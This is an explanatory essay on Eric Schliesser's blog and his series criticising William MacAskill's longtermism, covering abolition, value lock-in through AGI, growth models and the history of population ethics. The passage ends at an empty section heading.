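# Eric Schliesser's blog Digressions &amp; Impressions and its critique of longtermism

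## What is Digressions &amp; Impressions, and who writes it?

Digressions & Impressions is a philosophy blog by Eric Schliesser, professor of political theory at the University of Amsterdam. Schliesser trained as a historian of philosophy, and his posts tend to start with a text, often an old one, and go on to discuss politics, economics or the habits of academic philosophers. Since October 2022 he has also written for Crooked Timber, a long-running group blog by academics. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Schliesser's six-part series on the book, most of which appeared on Crooked Timber, is the core of his case against longtermism.

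### From Newton to political theory

Schliesser grew up in Amsterdam and studied international relations at Tufts University in the United States. He told Tremain (2022), in *Dialogues on Disability*, that he turned to philosophy partly because he was surprised that his professors had not foreseen the fall of the Berlin Wall and, as late as October 1989, still doubted that Germany would reunify. Much of his later writing about MacAskill expresses distrust of confident prediction. At Tufts he also took a year-long course on Newton's *Principia*, and he completed a doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2002. He then worked at Syracuse, Leiden and Ghent. In Ghent, as the effects of the financial crisis spread, he began to worry that his scholarship had little social use. After five years there he moved to Amsterdam's political science department, although he says he didn't really think of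 himself as a political theorist at the time.

Schliesser's book *Adam Smith: Systematic Philosopher and Public Thinker* (2017) presents Smith, who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, as a systematic philosopher who also meant to change his society. Two of its ideas bear on his critique of longtermism. Schliesser explained to Rhodes, in *Adam Smith as Systematic Philosopher and Public Thinker*, that Smith judged a theory by the consequences of taking it as true as well as by its truth. He also credits Smith with the idea that thinkers can be "intellectual legislators of mankind", a role Schliesser later asked MacAskill to justify.

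*Newton's Metaphysics* (2021) collects his essays on Newton. More recently he has become interested in liberal political thought, and in 2022 he was writing a commentary on *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Michel Foucault's lectures on liberalism as a way of governing. He calls his outlook a sceptical liberalism. Schliesser (2025), for instance, accepts the usual economic complaints about tariffs, but his own objection is that they express mistrust of people's judgement and favour the well-connected.

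### Where the blog has lived

Schliesser began blogging for fellow philosophers on *It is Only a Theory!*, a philosophy of science blog, and then became a lead contributor to New APPS, a group blog that by his account had many thousands of daily readers. He told Tremain that his main motive was anger at self-serving myths about the profession. Digressions & Impressions is his own blog and has a smaller readership. It has no editor or advertisements because he doesn't want incentives to shape what he writes. For years he aimed to publish a post a day.

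The blog was on Typepad, a commercial hosting service, by March 2014, the date of its comments policy. Typepad closed on 30 September 2025. TechRadar's *Long beloved Typepad blogging platform is shutting down for good* (2025) reported that the company would permanently delete accounts, blogs and all user content. Before the closure, users could export each blog as a single text file, according to company guidance reproduced in Michael Tsai's post *Typepad Shutting Down* (2025). It is unclear whether Schliesser saved his archive that way, and links to the old Typepad pages presumably no longer work.

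It is also uncertain when he moved to Substack, a newsletter platform. Reletter's directory entry, *My personal Substack*, lists the newsletter as free and daily, with 190 issues. The latest posts listed include a four-part reading of a 2023 book on Foucault, so the Substack was active well before Typepad closed. Because the entry is undated, it doesn't show how often he posts there in 2026.

Crooked Timber is the more reliable record. In the earliest post in his archive there, dated 29 October 2022, Schliesser (2022) traces the decline of the humanities to the declining importance of the Bible. As of June 2026, the latest post was from 30 October 2025. The site has versions of many pieces from his own blog, including five of the six posts on MacAskill's book, with their comment threads. Those five are the texts to cite for his critique. The site also has his early posts on chatbots, including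 one in which Schliesser (2023) describes spending part of a winter break with ChatGPT.

### How a post works

Schliesser usually opens a post by quoting someone else. His post of 30 October 2025, on the US constitution, begins with Thomas Jefferson's warning against "elective despotism", as James Madison quoted it in the *Federalist Papers*. Schliesser argues that the design of the American presidency itself invites this danger, because one person is head of state, leader of the government, head of the administration, and leader and chief fund-raiser of a party. He argues that nineteenth-century French and English liberals saw the risk and wanted to divide these jobs. A constitutional monarch would give people a figure to rally round, so that a demagogue could not fill that place. A prime minister would govern and could lose office by a vote in parliament, while a minister or senior official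 would run the civil service with some independence.

A June 2025 post on academic freedom begins with David Hume on the chance discovery, around 1130, of a copy of Justinian's digest of Roman law. It then turns to *Authentica habita*, a privilege that Emperor Frederick Barbarossa issued in 1155. It let scholars travel to a place of study and live there in safety. Schliesser concludes that academic freedom was at first a right to travel, which makes the granting and revoking of student visas unexpectedly important. He admits that this reading is anachronistic, since Bologna, whose lawyers had asked for the privilege, did not yet have a university as a corporate body.

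In October 2025 Schliesser also argued that it is a mistake to treat academic freedom as a kind of free speech, because the law in most places protects lying in political speech, while lying is wholly incompatible with scholarship.

The posts on MacAskill follow the same pattern. Schliesser (2023) opens *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* with MacAskill's remark that secular writers have said strikingly little about population ethics, the evaluation of acts that change who is born, how many people are born and how well they live. He follows the remark to its endnote, which sets aside the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school. Then he brings in people the passage leaves out, such as William Petty, who, while helping to subjugate Ireland in the seventeenth century, worked out how a state might manage its population. He also uses the word "recall" to refer to an earlier post that the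 reader is supposed to know.

This way of writing is good for finding an author's mistakes on a particular page but less good for developing one argument from start to finish. Throughout the series, Schliesser often promises to take up a point in a future post.

### Synthetic philosophy

In 2019 Schliesser introduced the term "synthetic philosophy" for a style of philosophy that crosses fields in this way. It draws together insights and arguments from the special sciences (separate disciplines such as biology or economics) to give a coherent account of a complex system. The philosopher then connects that account to the wider culture, to other philosophical projects, or to both. Schliesser wanted to give philosophers of science a better picture of what they already do. In his interview with Rhodes, he gave as examples Daniel Dennett and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who both write on minds and evolution.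 He also said that narrow expertise, however skilled, is fragile without a wider view.

Many readers took Schliesser to be recommending grand integration, in which the philosopher fits the results of all the sciences into one whole. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist philosopher of science, defends something close to that. Schliesser (2024) explained his unease with it in a post of 30 January 2024. He argues that nothing sufficiently constrains the "integrative glue" the philosopher adds to hold the sciences together. The project also invites the image of the philosopher as a creative genius with special insight into the totality of things, which he also rejects on moral grounds, as he notes Kitcher does. And he thinks the sciences have become so specialised that the attempt, though glorious, is futile.

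*What We Owe the Future* looks like large-scale synthetic philosophy by the 2019 definition. It draws on history, growth economics, climate science and forecasts about AI to support a moral conclusion, and Schliesser praises its range of examples. He names no longtermist when he raises his doubts in 2024, but they fit his earlier complaints about the book rather well. They also apply to his own blog, which covers nearly as many fields, although a blog post depends much less on getting all of them right at once.

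### Effective altruism, longtermism and MacAskill's book

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2022) traces it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. You pass a child drowning in a river and could save it at the price of an expensive suit. If you ought to save the child, perhaps you also ought to give up luxuries when the money could save a child in a poor country. MacAskill came across the argument at eighteen in Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", according to a New Yorker profile, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022). He went on to help found the movement, which set out to help the global poor. By 2022, the profile notes, many of his followers worried more about runaway AI.

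One concern leads fairly directly to the other. Singer argues that distance in space does not weaken a duty to help, and longtermists argue the same about distance in time. MacAskill's example is a hiker who breaks a glass bottle on a trail. If a child is going to cut herself on the pieces, it hardly seems to matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. Future people may also vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so a movement looking for the most good per pound will start to consider the far future. The case for longtermism depends most on a further claim, that people today can tell which acts will make the far future better. Many effective altruists accept Singer's argument without becoming longtermists. Hyde, reviewing MacAskill's book, treats longtermism as one part of the movement, whose cornerstone was MacAskill's earlier *Doing Good Better* (2015).

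In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, one after another. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) opens with his thought experiment. If humanity survives for long, nearly all of the experience in those lives still lies ahead. MacAskill identifies two broad ways people alive today could affect it. They can change the values that guide later societies, or they can help civilisation survive at all.

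MacAskill's main historical case about values is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks was not inevitable. He gives a good deal of the credit to a small group of Quakers. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes at length his portrait of one of them, Benjamin Lay. MacAskill calls Lay a "moral entrepreneur", someone who changes a society's moral views by argument, example and organising. He argues that such people can succeed during a period of plasticity, when a society's values can still change fairly easily. He compares history to molten glass, which anyone can shape while it is hot but which then sets, in a beautiful shape or a deformed one. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) summarises the claim as early plasticity giving way to later rigidity. MacAskill is especially interested in value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes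 fixed for a very long time, because it could make flawed values permanent. He expects the danger to come chiefly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He says writing let ideas shape societies for thousands of years, and AI could extend that to millions. He therefore wants to keep values open and diverse for as long as possible.

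The chapters on survival cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and long stagnation. MacAskill judges that even warming of seven to ten degrees would be unlikely to lead directly to collapse, though it would be a colossal injustice to poor countries in the tropics. Stagnation worries him because new ideas are getting harder to find while birth rates fall, so technical progress could stall. He then turns to population ethics, because how bad the end of civilisation would be depends heavily on whether it is a loss that future people never exist. His practical advice includes political activism, voting, having children, and earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career to donate much of the income.

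In her Asterisk review of *What We Owe The Future*, Kelsey Piper reports that effective altruists who share MacAskill's worldview found his priorities out of line with what most longtermists work on. An objection to the book therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every longtermist.

### The six posts

After Schliesser wrote about a Twitter thread by MacAskill and the last pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped modern population ethics, many people told him to read *What We Owe the Future*. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, begins by setting aside two topics. The first is the good that effective altruism has done outside longtermism, which he calls "mostly wonderful stuff". The second is MacAskill's association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed earlier that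 month, though Schliesser adds that the movement had benefited from fraud. He also concedes that a book written partly to build a movement need not meet the standards of a journal article.

| Part | Date | Passage it opens with or responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 November 2022 | MacAskill on extreme climate change |
| 2 | 26 November 2022 | MacAskill on abolition and Benjamin Lay |
| 3 | 5 December 2022 | MacAskill on history as molten glass |
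| 4 | 13 January 2023 | MacAskill on Parfit and population ethics |
| 5 | January 2023 | No copy in his Crooked Timber archive |
| 6 | 3 March 2023 | Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, on conscience |

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) explains that he stopped the series in mid-January, before its last post, because most of his remaining objections concerned genuine uncertainty or disputes in metaethics that specialists already knew. He had also grown uneasy because longtermists kept saying that their critics did not understand them, yet they seemed to him not to understand why they provoked such hostility. A passage in Kukathas about being forced to act against one's conscience suggested an explanation, and he returned to the series to set it out.

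## Does longtermism misread history, politics and economic growth?

The first three posts on *What We Owe the Future* mostly dispute its empirical claims about how dangers combine, how slavery ended, whether values can become permanently fixed and why growth might stop. Schliesser calls some of his objections extrinsic, because they appeal to an aim MacAskill didn't set himself, such as repairing past injustice. Others are intrinsic, because they concern how well MacAskill pursues his own aims. A longtermist therefore can't attribute them to a difference in values.

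### Climate change and injustice

MacAskill doubts that extreme warming would cause collapse because he thinks rich countries could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land would open up for farming. Schliesser says the book confronts injustice only in this passage, which mentions the colossal injustice to poor tropical countries. He expects civil war, famine, flooding and emigration in the countries that did least to cause the warming, and thinks some of the damage is already visible in places such as Pakistan and Sri Lanka. One would expect the diagnosis to lead to a discussion of reparations, or at least of prevention for the countries at risk.

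He attributes the omission partly to the theory, in which the interests of a vast number of possible people outweigh those of the living. Compensation for past harm then looks like a poor use of money to anyone maximising future value. He adds that the book's "we" doesn't seem to include the victims.

MacAskill can reply that he repeatedly rejects sacrificing present people to an uncertain future, and that he thinks cleaner air alone would justify rapid decarbonisation. Schliesser anticipates the first point by arguing that declining to sacrifice people is different from undoing harm they have already suffered. He is right, but it doesn't follow that a longtermist must oppose reparations. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) distinguish weak longtermism, which holds that the long-term future is among the key moral priorities, from strong longtermism, which holds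 that it is the key priority. MacAskill's book defends the weak view, which leaves room for duties of justice. Schliesser's objection has much more force against the strong view.

### Where the probabilities come from

MacAskill puts the risk of a breakdown in international coordination at around one in three, and the risk of prolonged technological stagnation at about the same. Schliesser complains that the endnotes for such figures often lead to a website, with the calculations buried in papers cited there. In Part 2, he checks the sourcing for MacAskill's claim that uniformity in the global response to Covid-19 caused millions of deaths. MacAskill gives no source for it, and the only citation in the preceding paragraph led Schliesser to a 2020 blog post by the economist John Cochrane that doesn't make the claim.

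He also makes the more technical charge that MacAskill treats connected risks as independent. A world war, for example, would wreck international coordination and probably much else. If two risks each have a one in three chance of occurring, the chance of both is one in nine if they are independent, but one in three if they always occur together. Ignoring the connection would therefore badly understate the chance of several disasters at once.

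It is less clear that MacAskill ignores it. The passage Schliesser quotes gives two separate estimates and doesn't multiply them. As Schliesser acknowledges, MacAskill also writes that a war between great powers would raise many other risks. A figure such as 1% for an engineered pandemic could already include scenarios in which war breaks out. If so, it isn't too optimistic in the way Schliesser suggests. Readers can't easily tell from the book alone, so the complaint about hidden calculations seems to me more damaging.

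MacAskill reports a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050, or a little under 1% a year. If that annual risk continued, the chance by 2100 would be slightly over half, as he says. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether 23% was a good estimate.

### Do longtermists neglect institutions?

Schliesser's main intrinsic objection is that MacAskill uses phrases such as "the international system" without explaining how that system works. MacAskill himself says that the survival of civilisation, and so of any movement to change values, depends largely on cooperation between great powers. A book about building such a movement therefore needs some theory of international politics.

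Longtermists were already working on institutions when Schliesser wrote his first post. Barrett and Schmidt had published their paper two months earlier, in September 2022. They define institutions as the rules that shape human interaction, including laws and informal norms, and argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Institutions have enormous resources. The US federal budget for 2022, for example, was about $6 trillion. A good institution helps with many dangers, and institutions often last because earlier choices constrain later ones. New technology may make them even more durable.

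Barrett and Schmidt also think that institutions avoid some familiar moral difficulties. Suppose you can either save a hundred people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand people on average, but many people think taking it would be fanatical. A single donor trying to influence the far future may face a similar choice, whereas a government has a much better chance of making a difference. It is also less troubling to demand a great deal, or to demand impartiality, from a government than from a private person. Barrett and Schmidt concede that the difficulties may return for individuals who try to reform institutions.

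Their paper answers the charge against longtermism as a whole and cites MacAskill's book on institutional experiments. But they write that there was "almost no political philosophy explicitly engaging with longtermist thought", so Schliesser had found a real gap. MacAskill's work has since moved towards this area. The *William MacAskill* page of Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists several pieces from January 2026 on international control of AI, including "AGI and World Government", written with Rose Hadshar, and "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion".

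### Who ended slavery?

Schliesser objects that MacAskill presents abolition as a story of moral persuasion. In MacAskill's account, Schliesser writes, moral change ended slavery, "not revolution, war, or the buying off of slaveowners". The book singles out Benjamin Lay but omits John Brown, Abraham Lincoln, and the leaders of the Haitian revolution, Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines. Haiti appears mainly in the endnotes, and Schliesser doesn't recall any mention of the US Civil War.

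MacAskill says that a full account of abolition would need its own book and would cover resistance by enslaved people. He focuses on the parts that are hard to explain because he wants to know whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it might easily not have happened. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he finds nothing mysterious in enslaved people's resistance, which occurred in many slave societies. He finds it more surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it, and he asks why a successful campaign arose in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. He offers the Quakers as "part of the answer".

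This is a sound way to choose evidence for that question, because something common to many slave societies can't by itself explain what was different about Britain. Schliesser quotes the explanation in full but doesn't quite answer it. His list of missing people would be a better objection to a general history of abolition.

But MacAskill also tells readers to look to the abolitionists for "how to make moral change, too", and keeps a print of Lay beside his monitor. Someone who wants to copy a successful movement needs to know everything that made it succeed, including the unsurprising parts. If slavery in the United States ended only through war, and slaveowners elsewhere gave way only for money, moral argument was at most one cause among several. Haiti is a problem for MacAskill even on his own terms. Resistance was common, but a revolt that overthrew slavery across a whole colony was extraordinary,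 and it may well have been as contingent as the Quaker campaign.

Schliesser also objects to longtermism's account of the history of ideas. Lay admired the earlier writer Thomas Tryon and modelled some of his behaviour on the ancient Cynics, whom he knew through Thomas Stanley's history of philosophy. The early Stoics were arguably against slavery, and some cultures had no slavery. These examples make abolition less of a Quaker invention, but they do little to reduce the importance of moral argument, since most of them are examples of it.

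### Is society plastic now?

MacAskill's argument about lock-in rests on three claims: society is relatively plastic now, people can shape its future values, and plastic periods tend to be followed by rigid ones. He models this on the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of competing philosophies in ancient China. By the Song dynasty, many centuries later, Chinese culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period to the Hundred Schools.

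Schliesser replies that MacAskill offers no measure of plasticity. MacAskill's own evidence for plasticity is that many moral views are competing and none has won. Yet elsewhere in the book he worries about homogeneity and a "single global culture", which hardly suggests open competition. A uniform culture may still be easy to change, but that is not the evidence MacAskill gives.

The period in the Chinese example is also known as the Warring States, and Schliesser sees a similar mixture of war and intellectual energy in Renaissance Italy. He suspects that the absence of an empire helps different values to survive. Such pluralism can also arise without war. Max Weber attributed it to the division of labour, and Plato and al-Farabi associated it with democratic freedom. On this view, anyone afraid of rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and protect diversity. MacAskill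 mentions institutional design but, according to Schliesser, doesn't use it in his argument.

Schliesser is less fair when he warns MacAskill against joining "team lock-in". Stein points out in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill urges people to keep society's values open to change, because later generations will probably know better. But to stop one set of values from taking over completely, people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Persson and Savulescu (2024) add in *On the prospects of longtermism* that tolerance may let its enemies grow strong enough to destroy it.

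### Does lock-in require world peace?

Schliesser finds MacAskill's comparison of AI with writing unpersuasive because writing also produced an explosion of new ideas. He adds that technology often reflects existing values, and that rivals can use the same technology for opposite ends. He accuses MacAskill of neglecting both the philosophy of technology and science and technology studies, and of "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for passing judgement in a field where one lacks expertise.

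He is right that technology needn't make values uniform. But the lock-in argument depends on the power to enforce a set of values without relying on other people, which writing doesn't give anyone. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how such enforcement might work. Schliesser quoted an earlier version of the paper in 2022.

They first argue that an AI system could store a much fuller version of someone's values than a book like the Bible does, and apply it to new cases. The Bible's writers left no record of what they would have thought about new technologies. The AI system's operators could keep many copies in different places. If damage strikes the copies at random, the chance that it corrupts a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies rises.

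The next step is to secure obedience by having AI systems do the work that rulers now leave to officials and soldiers, who have desires of their own. The institution could catch gradual changes in the systems' goals by restarting an untouched copy of the original and having it evaluate its successors. Finally, an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could watch for rivals and stop them from arming. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and holding off rivals, but less sure about obedience, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend.

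Schliesser focuses on the claim that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years or more if a large majority of the leading economic and military powers together created it and armed it against attack. He concludes that lock-in depends on something close to world peace, which he finds utopian while climate change is putting states under growing stress.

Schliesser mistakes the sentence's sufficient condition for a necessary one. Finnveden and colleagues say they assume a single dominant power to show that stability is feasible "at least in those circumstances", and they think it plausible that such conditions "wouldn't be necessary in practice". Conquest could also produce a dominant power without any agreement. In the same post, Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest, which is hard to reconcile with his own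 claim that lock-in needs peace.

Part of the objection still stands, because Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is possible and discuss only briefly how likely it is. They also consider getting rival powers to agree a bigger obstacle than cost. MacAskill needs a further argument that somebody will actually bring lock-in about.

He has since tried to supply one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes several routes to lock-in, some of which need no world government. A single country could entrench its own values and later become dominant. Two rivals could sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it. If defence became much easier than attack, an existing balance of power could last indefinitely. A government that could secure itself for only ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill thinks many people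 would try to entrench themselves, since rulers have often tried before.

The essay also contains something like the measure Schliesser asked for. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. This makes the claim more definite, but the estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, so it is open to the same complaint Schliesser made about the numbers in the book.

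Persson and Savulescu accept that values could lock in, but they doubt that longtermism will be among them. It would first have to become a leading ideal throughout the world, and most people care far more about themselves, their families and the near future. MacAskill admits that he took a long time to accept it. This is a good reason not to expect longtermism to become dominant through persuasion. But a small group with enough power might be able to lock in other values without persuading anyone.

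### Fewer people, fewer ideas

MacAskill's worry about stagnation draws on growth economics. In the Solow–Swan model, output (Y) depends on capital (K), the number of workers (L) and the level of technology (A). A common version is Y = K^a × (A × L)^(1−a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while the total cost of replacing worn-out machines rises with the number of machines. Saving and investing more therefore makes workers richer only up to a point. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as technology does, and the model doesn't explain why technology grows.

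The economist Charles (Chad) Jones adds the explanation that people discover ideas, so more people discover more of them. Ideas are also non-rivalrous, meaning one person can use an idea without leaving less for anyone else. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks, which it may, because women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average. In standard models, living standards then stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

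If a population shrinks by 1% a year forever, the total work its members will ever do is about 100 times what they do this year. The supply of new ideas is then finite too, even if people never stop looking for them. MacAskill compares a future world with a smaller population to one in which only the Swiss invent things.

Schliesser, following one of MacAskill's endnotes, calls Jones's model a dressed-up version of Solow–Swan. This rather understates the model, because Jones tries to explain the technical progress that Solow–Swan takes as given. But Schliesser's main point is about forecasting. Jones warned that his results "are not a forecast", and small errors become enormous over long periods. An economy growing at 1.5% a year is 1.28 times as large after 50 years as one that started at the same size and grew at 1%. After 1,000 years it is about 140 times as large.

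This rules out any useful estimate of how rich people will be in the year 3000. MacAskill needs only the claim that growth will fade if the number of researchers keeps falling and nothing replaces them, which could be true even if every estimate of future income were badly wrong. Those two conditions are the weak points, and Jones describes how each could fail. Groups with high fertility could come to make up more of the population, or AI could take over some of the work of finding ideas.

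Schliesser also complains that neither MacAskill nor Jones really considers educating much of the world to Swiss standards. He suspects that they pass over it because the gain would come only once. But Jones has asked elsewhere how many talented researchers the world missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors, according to a paper summary quoted in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blogger's reading list. The same list includes an estimate that temporary changes account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s, so one-time gains can evidently keep an economy growing for decades. Schliesser's complaint is stronger against MacAskill, whose book, he says, doesn't treat the development of poor countries as an especially important goal.

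### Can value per atom keep rising?

MacAskill separately argues that today's growth must end. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in 10,000 years. There are fewer than 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each atom would have to support about 10^19 times today's world output. Schliesser asks why the value people get from each atom couldn't keep increasing. Economic output measures what people value, and that can increase without using more matter, as when someone writes a better song.

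Holden Karnofsky, who had made a similar argument about atoms, takes up this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He concedes that such growth is possible in theory, then asks what it would involve. Suppose that the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass even this total after roughly 9,000 years, and would then have to keep growing.

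*This can go on pt 2*, a reply to Karnofsky, draws the opposite lesson, that if large long-run growth rates offend our intuitions, we should distrust the intuitions. Those intuitions probably aren't worth much. Schliesser is right that counting atoms doesn't prove a limit, and MacAskill says only that growth on this scale doesn't seem possible. But anyone who expects 2% growth to last 10,000 years needs a positive reason, and a trend of a few centuries is a poor one. Slower growth could continue for much longer, so the argument doesn't support the idea that stagnation is near.

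### What AI does to the stagnation argument

Schliesser prefers to think that the growth model led MacAskill to write so much about AI. If progress depends on the number of researchers, and that number is going to fall, artificial researchers are an obvious solution. This explanation is more charitable than that of some critics, who point to the movement's donors in Silicon Valley.

AI systems now do some research themselves, so this way out looks much less speculative than it did in 2022. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would drive explosive technological development. He expects progress to slow once people and machines have made most of the possible discoveries. *The industrial explosion* estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold in an early stage in which AI directs human workers, through more productive workers,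 better-run organisations and a move of more people into manual jobs. At 2% growth a year, the same rise would take about 116 years. The tenfold estimate concerns an economy that doesn't yet exist, and it may be far too high.

Even a much smaller effect would weaken the case that falling birth rates would cause a long stagnation. It would also give governments less time to decide who controls the systems that could make lock-in possible.

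## Who may shape the values of the future, and where did the idea come from?

Being able to fix the values of later societies would not entitle people alive today to do so. At the end of Part 2, Schliesser complains that MacAskill never says what gives him and other longtermists, whom Schliesser calls "self-elect", the authority to be "philosophical legislators". By this he means thinkers who set out to fix the values by which later people will live. He adds that someone whom one person considers a moral entrepreneur is, to another, a "dude with a savior complex on steroids".

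Part 6 applies the charge to a passage in which MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, "we" should push for open-minded values. He adds that it would be even better to remove the risk altogether, and to do so transparently, because nobody has a reason to race to entrench their values if everyone knows it can't be done. Schliesser grants that the intentions are good and that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. He objects to the "we" because a small movement is presuming to act for humanity without consent from the living and with no way to get consent from future people.

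The obvious reply is that MacAskill's book tries to persuade readers, who are free to reject its argument, whereas a law binds even people who disagree with it. Every reformer also tries to influence later people. Benjamin Lay wanted slavery gone for good, and the nineteenth-century liberals Schliesser admires designed constitutions for people not yet born. People who do nothing about carbon emissions also shape the future without asking those who will live in it. Nobody has ever had the consent of future people, so the lack of it can't by itself count against longtermists.

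MacAskill's own theory weakens this reply. An ordinary reformer leaves later people free to reverse the reform, but if values are about to become fixed, whoever is most persuasive now might settle them permanently. MacAskill also recommends voting and political activism, and a government that adopts a programme can force people to comply. Schliesser notes that MacAskill doesn't say how much force would be acceptable. Even an elected government, which has some authority over the living, has none from people who will be born in a thousand years.

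The values MacAskill wants to promote give him a better defence. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* stresses his call for a morally exploratory world that keeps its options open, which would leave most of the legislating to later people. Barrett's co-author Schmidt takes the liberal case further in *The Freedom of Future People*, arguing that securing the freedom of later generations can justify some limits on freedom now, for example to slow climate change. He expects few severe conflicts, because present and future freedom largely depend on the same things. A longtermist who aims to secure people's freedom needn't choose their ends for them.

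Schliesser answers that promoting a plurality of values is different from accepting deep and lasting disagreement. Accepting such disagreement would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. MacAskill's praise of exploration gives little reassurance to a devout community that wants to hand down its way of life unchanged. This is a gap in the book, though MacAskill could fill it without giving up much, since such communities also keep the world diverse.

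### Parfit's high hopes

Schliesser thinks MacAskill got some of this confidence from Derek Parfit, whom he calls much more cautious about society. In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, which Schliesser discussed in his earlier post, Parfit argues that belief in God prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Because open disbelief by a majority is recent, Parfit considers non-religious ethics still very young and thinks nobody can tell yet whether people will come to agree about it as they do in mathematics. He concludes in the last sentence that "it is not irrational to have high hopes", a line quoted in a review of his later work, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

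The book ends on that word partly by accident. In *Parfit*, Edmonds (2023) describes how two friends finished the last chapter while Parfit slept for most of a day. One of them, Ewald, remembered that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had ended his great book with the word "failure". They cut a dull paragraph that came after the one about hope and moved a quotation from Nietzsche to the front. It describes an open sea that thinkers can sail again now that belief in God is fading.

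In Part 4, Schliesser says that Parfit has "soft-Nietzschean reasons" for leaving religious writers out of the history of ethics. Nietzsche thought the loss of God left people free to create values, and he called genuine philosophers commanders and legislators. Parfit's reasons are presumably "soft" because he expected people to discover moral truths by reasoning rather than create them.

This difference affects the charge because, if moral truths resemble mathematical ones, someone who finds one needs no mandate to announce it, just as a mathematician needs none to announce a theorem. But a moral truth, unlike a theorem, can require people to live differently. Those who believe they have found one would still need authority to enforce it, and they might be mistaken. MacAskill agrees that such mistakes are dangerous, which is one of his main reasons for fearing lock-in.

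### Population ethics before 1984

MacAskill says that secular writers hardly discussed population ethics before *Reasons and Persons*, apart from brief remarks by the early utilitarians and their critics and sporadic attention later. Schliesser thinks MacAskill has left out most of the history. In the sixteenth century, writers on "reason of state", the art of preserving and strengthening a government, already treated the size and quality of a population as a ruler's concern, and did so in quite secular terms. A century later, William Petty made the study of population more scientific.

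Schliesser also sees no good reason to exclude religious writers, since several shaped early utilitarianism. One was Thomas Malthus, the clergyman who argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Another group is the founders of modern statistics, including Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his successors Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher. All three developed new statistical techniques and promoted selective human breeding.

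MacAskill defines population ethics as any evaluation of acts that change who is born and how well they live. Petty and Galton clearly count as population ethicists under that definition. But they mostly asked what kind of population would make a state strong or a people "fit", while Parfit asked whether an extra happy life makes the world better in itself, and how to weigh the number of lives against their quality.

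That narrower question has a shorter history. In *Utilitarianism*, published on Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2026) points out that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, all wanted to limit population. Francis Place took legal risks in the 1820s to tell people about contraception, and he rejected coercion. By Quiggin's account, these writers cared about everyone who would actually be born but gave no weight to merely possible people. Sidgwick changed this in 1874, when he wrote that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible.

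Average and total happiness can rank populations very differently. Suppose one world has 1 billion people with an average happiness of 50, and another has 4 billion with an average of 20. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 80 billion against 50 billion. A third world of 100 billion people, each with a happiness of just 1, has a higher total than either. On the total view, for any happy population, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

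Quiggin accuses longtermists of taking that conclusion to its limit and would like to return to Bentham and Mill. In the comments, the political philosopher Chris Bertram objects that this isn't so easy, because policies affect who has children and when, so the government has no fixed set of children "who would actually be born" to consider. Judging outcomes by average happiness also leads to an odd result, since creating a very happy person would make things worse if everyone else were slightly happier than that person.

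Quiggin also says that Sidgwick asserted his view in a few pages without really arguing for it. MacAskill therefore seems about right that Parfit's question got little sustained attention before him. But Schliesser is right about the wider subject, and a book that defines the field so broadly should have said more about it.

### What a bad history can show

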